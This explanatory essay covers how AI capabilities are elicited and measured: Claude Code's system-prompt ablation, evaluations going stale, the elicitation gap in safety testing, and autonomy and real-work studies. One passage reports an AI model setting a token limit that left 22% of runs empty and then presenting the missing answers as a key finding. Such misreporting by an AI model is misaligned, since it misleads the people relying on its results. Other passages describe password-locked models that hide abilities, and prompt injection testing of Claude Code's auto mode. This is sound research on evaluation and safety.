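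### Harder tasks and fewer assumptions

Cherny told Platformer that he experiments with every new model to find the limits of what it can do. At Startup School he recommended forgetting what earlier models could not do and giving Claude a task that "seems a little bit too hard", along with a way to check its own work.

The Bun rewrite came from this sort of habit. According to The AI Corner, an engineer who works on Bun had tried the same rewrite with each new generation of models, and none succeeded until Opus 5. Bun has a large test suite, so the model could check its work as it went. But the engineer also used a new Claude Code feature that runs many agents at once, so the harness may partly explain the success.

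Cherny's other early method was to hand the prototype to colleagues and see what they did with it. The Claude Code team now does this more formally. Wu told Willison that Anthropic's employees and a few early customers get each feature first. The team releases it to everyone only if enough of these people use it and keep using it.

### Deleting the system prompt

The most systematic method Cherny describes is ablation, which means removing part of a system to measure what that part contributed. In the July talk he applies it to Claude Code's system prompt:

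1. Delete the whole prompt.
2. Run the model without it and see where it fails.
3. Put the lines back one at a time and measure what each one changes.
4. Keep a line only if it prevents a failure that the model otherwise repeats.
5. Start again when the next model comes out.

Anthropic's own team does step 3, while step 4 is Cherny's advice to other developers. He thinks developers can't predict which instructions a model needs, and the model has to read every instruction each time it runs. He also recommends that Claude Code users delete their own standing instructions every six months. Anyone can try the first two steps, because setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SIMPLE=1` removes all the prompts, including those that describe the tools.

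For Opus 5, the team removed over 80% of the system prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to write no comments in code by default, which was included because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The instruction was bad advice for very complex code, or for a user who wanted comments. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code. Wu told Willison that older models still get the full prompt because they lack the judgement to do without it.

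Cherny says the model is slightly smarter with no prompts at all. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about the 80% cut, saying it caused "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Both claims can be true because they make different comparisons, but neither comes with a figure. OpenAI does give figures for its own models, in guidance that Willison quotes. In a sample of internal coding runs, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. Anthropic also dropped somewhat less than 80% of its guidance, since the team moved some of the instructions into tool descriptions and into files that Claude opens when it needs them.

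Cherny keeps some prompts because they help people use the product and make Claude behave as users expect. Coding benchmarks mostly don't measure this. For example, Wu says users hate it when Claude finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue, so the team is writing separate tests for such behaviour.

Ablation can mislead when instructions overlap. If two lines both tell the model to run the tests, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Claude Code's old prompt had this kind of overlap, since it sometimes repeated the tool descriptions. Starting from an empty prompt avoids this problem, but a line that works only together with another can then look useless when tested alone.

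Rare failures are a more serious problem. A line that prevents one disastrous deletion in 10,000 sessions would probably never qualify under step 4, since nobody would see the failure twice. Anthropic originally wrote some of its strongest rules to prevent this kind of accident. The team has not left everything to the model's judgement, though. Cherny says that, apart from the interface, nearly all the code left in the harness concerns safety, permissions and static analysis (checking code without running it).

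### Why evaluations don't last

At Startup School, Hu suggested that evaluations stay in place while prompts change. Cherny only partly agreed. In Huxiu's translation, he says an evaluation lasts a little longer than a harness, perhaps one to three model generations. After that, models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them, and the team has to write a harder one based on the failures it sees in use.

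The same thing happened at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the group's own work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Even when a test stays in use, the harness around it often changes. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project well enough for a paying client. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. But the later runs also used stronger scaffolding, so the rise combines the effects of the model and the scaffolding. MindStudio, a software vendor, similarly complains that OpenAI's launch chart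 for GPT-6 Astra compared a 99.9% score, obtained with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, with scores that older models got under less favourable conditions.

### A failed test doesn't prove the model can't do it

Cherny talks about building products and doesn't apply his argument to safety testing, but it implies fairly directly that a model's score on a safety test in one harness is only a minimum. The difference between that score and the model's best possible score is the elicitation gap. A model that succeeds has the ability, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right tools, instructions or budget.

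Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, matters most when a company wants evidence that a model can't do something, such as break into a corporate network. Weak elicitation makes that evidence look stronger than it is, and a product released six months later could reveal the ability without any retraining.

Researchers were working on this before Claude Code existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolding and choosing the best of several answers. It expressed each gain as the increase in training compute needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Some techniques also involved a little extra training, so not all of the gains were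 strictly latent capability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) often worked too, though less reliably.

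That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had hidden. Testers have to suspect that an ability exists before they can try to elicit it, and nobody at Anthropic had thought to test whether Claude could find out which song was playing.

The developers' safety frameworks now include rules about elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as in force in mid-2025, told testers to assume that attackers might get around safeguards or steal the model. Testers were to use versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The policy also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for tests with the best available scaffolds and a version of the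 model that rarely refuses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported tests on such "helpful-only" versions.

How well a model performs in a test depends on its token budget as well as its tools. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran models on simulated networks and found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The improvement had not levelled off at the higher limit. An attacker could get this gain just by spending more money, so a company that stopped its test at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the risk.

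These rules narrow the elicitation gap but can't close it, because "best available" means best available on the day of the test. The remaining gap is often small once a model has basic tools, but it can still be large, as it was on CORE-Bench. Testers usually can't tell in advance whether it will be small or large.

### Do users give models too little autonomy?

Users can also keep a model from doing things that a product allows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. In the study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

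The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could already have handled more autonomy than users gave them. Users seem to need time to build trust. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by the time they had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than new users, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching.

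The study's finding that users grant models less autonomy than they could handle is an inference. Nobody tested it by giving a random group of users more autonomous settings. A long turn isn't necessarily successful, users were probably bringing different tasks by January, and the product was changing too. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Better evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Autonomy and success rose together there, though newer models could explain much of this.

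How much a model achieves also depends on who is using it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which a classifier rated how well each user understood the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the type and value of the work. A company that judged its model by average use would therefore underestimate it. The most skilled users reveal more about what a model can do at all, and so do skilled attackers.

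### High scores and rejected work

Epoch AI's tests are a reason to doubt that users are simply too cautious. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

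Hong and colleagues count that as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. It had plenty of autonomy, and an earlier check by a supervisor might have caught the mistake.

In the November round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again found that no model met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but Astra averaged 65% on real work, 17 points below Fable. A company that relied on the index would have thought the two models were about equally useful.

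A single score is part of the problem because it averages over different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had already split the index for the previous versions and found Astra ahead overall but behind on software engineering, where it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Realistic tasks don't settle the ranking either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering.

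Product overhang suggests that benchmarks underestimate models, but Epoch's results show that benchmarks can also overestimate them, because they favour clearly defined tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's own scores are still minimums, because a model with one attempt and no help doesn't get the feedback that a real employee or Claude Code user would normally have. The scores are a better measure of whether a model can replace a worker than of everything it could do with one.

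### What products don't reveal

Product teams look for abilities people will pay for. Anthropic would not ship a feature for stealing passwords, so ordinary product development is unlikely to show how well a model can steal them. Popularity is a poor guide to ability even for harmless features. Wu was surprised by how many people liked remote control, which connects a phone to a Claude Code session on a laptop. Users told Wu that they plug in their laptops at night and direct Claude from the couch. The feature succeeded because it was convenient, so its popularity is little evidence of what the model can do. Drawing with OpenCV is a surprising ability, but it might never attract enough active users to meet the team's bar.

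Usage data are limited in a similar way. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the group of API actions with the highest average risk score consisted of building back doors to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were tests, but it can't be sure. To protect customers' privacy, the analysis also leaves out activity that only a few customers engage in, and a new and dangerous use would probably start with only a few customers.

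By the time a product reveals what a model can do, people outside the company may have had the model for months. Any of Anthropic's API customers could have built Cherny's prototype before he did. If the ability had been dangerous, withholding Claude Code would not have kept the ability from those customers.

A company can learn some of what its models can do by using its products internally before release. Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code for about three months before the public did, and its staff had auto mode, the automated permission check, from January 2026, two months before its public release. This is much better than learning everything from customers. It works best if internal use begins before outsiders get the underlying model, which was not the case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Internal use is also limited because employees mostly want the product to work and have little reason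 to attack it.

Wu told Willison that, for auto mode, Anthropic ran thousands of evaluations and hired outside testers to trick Claude with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Cherny says that Anthropic can no longer demonstrate a successful prompt injection against Opus 5 with all its defences switched on. That is good evidence that attacks have become harder, but a failed search can't rule out an attack that someone cleverer might find. Wu said more cautiously that auto mode doesn't catch everything.

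Cherny told Platformer that Anthropic wanted any product it built to involve coding partly because that "helps us study safety". In the same sentence he gave a commercial reason, that it helps Anthropic build better coding models. He didn't explain how it helps with safety, but the autonomy study is a good example of what he may have meant. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when the user steps in. It can't reliably link one request to the next for agents that customers build on its API, so it knows much less about how Claude behaves in other companies' products.
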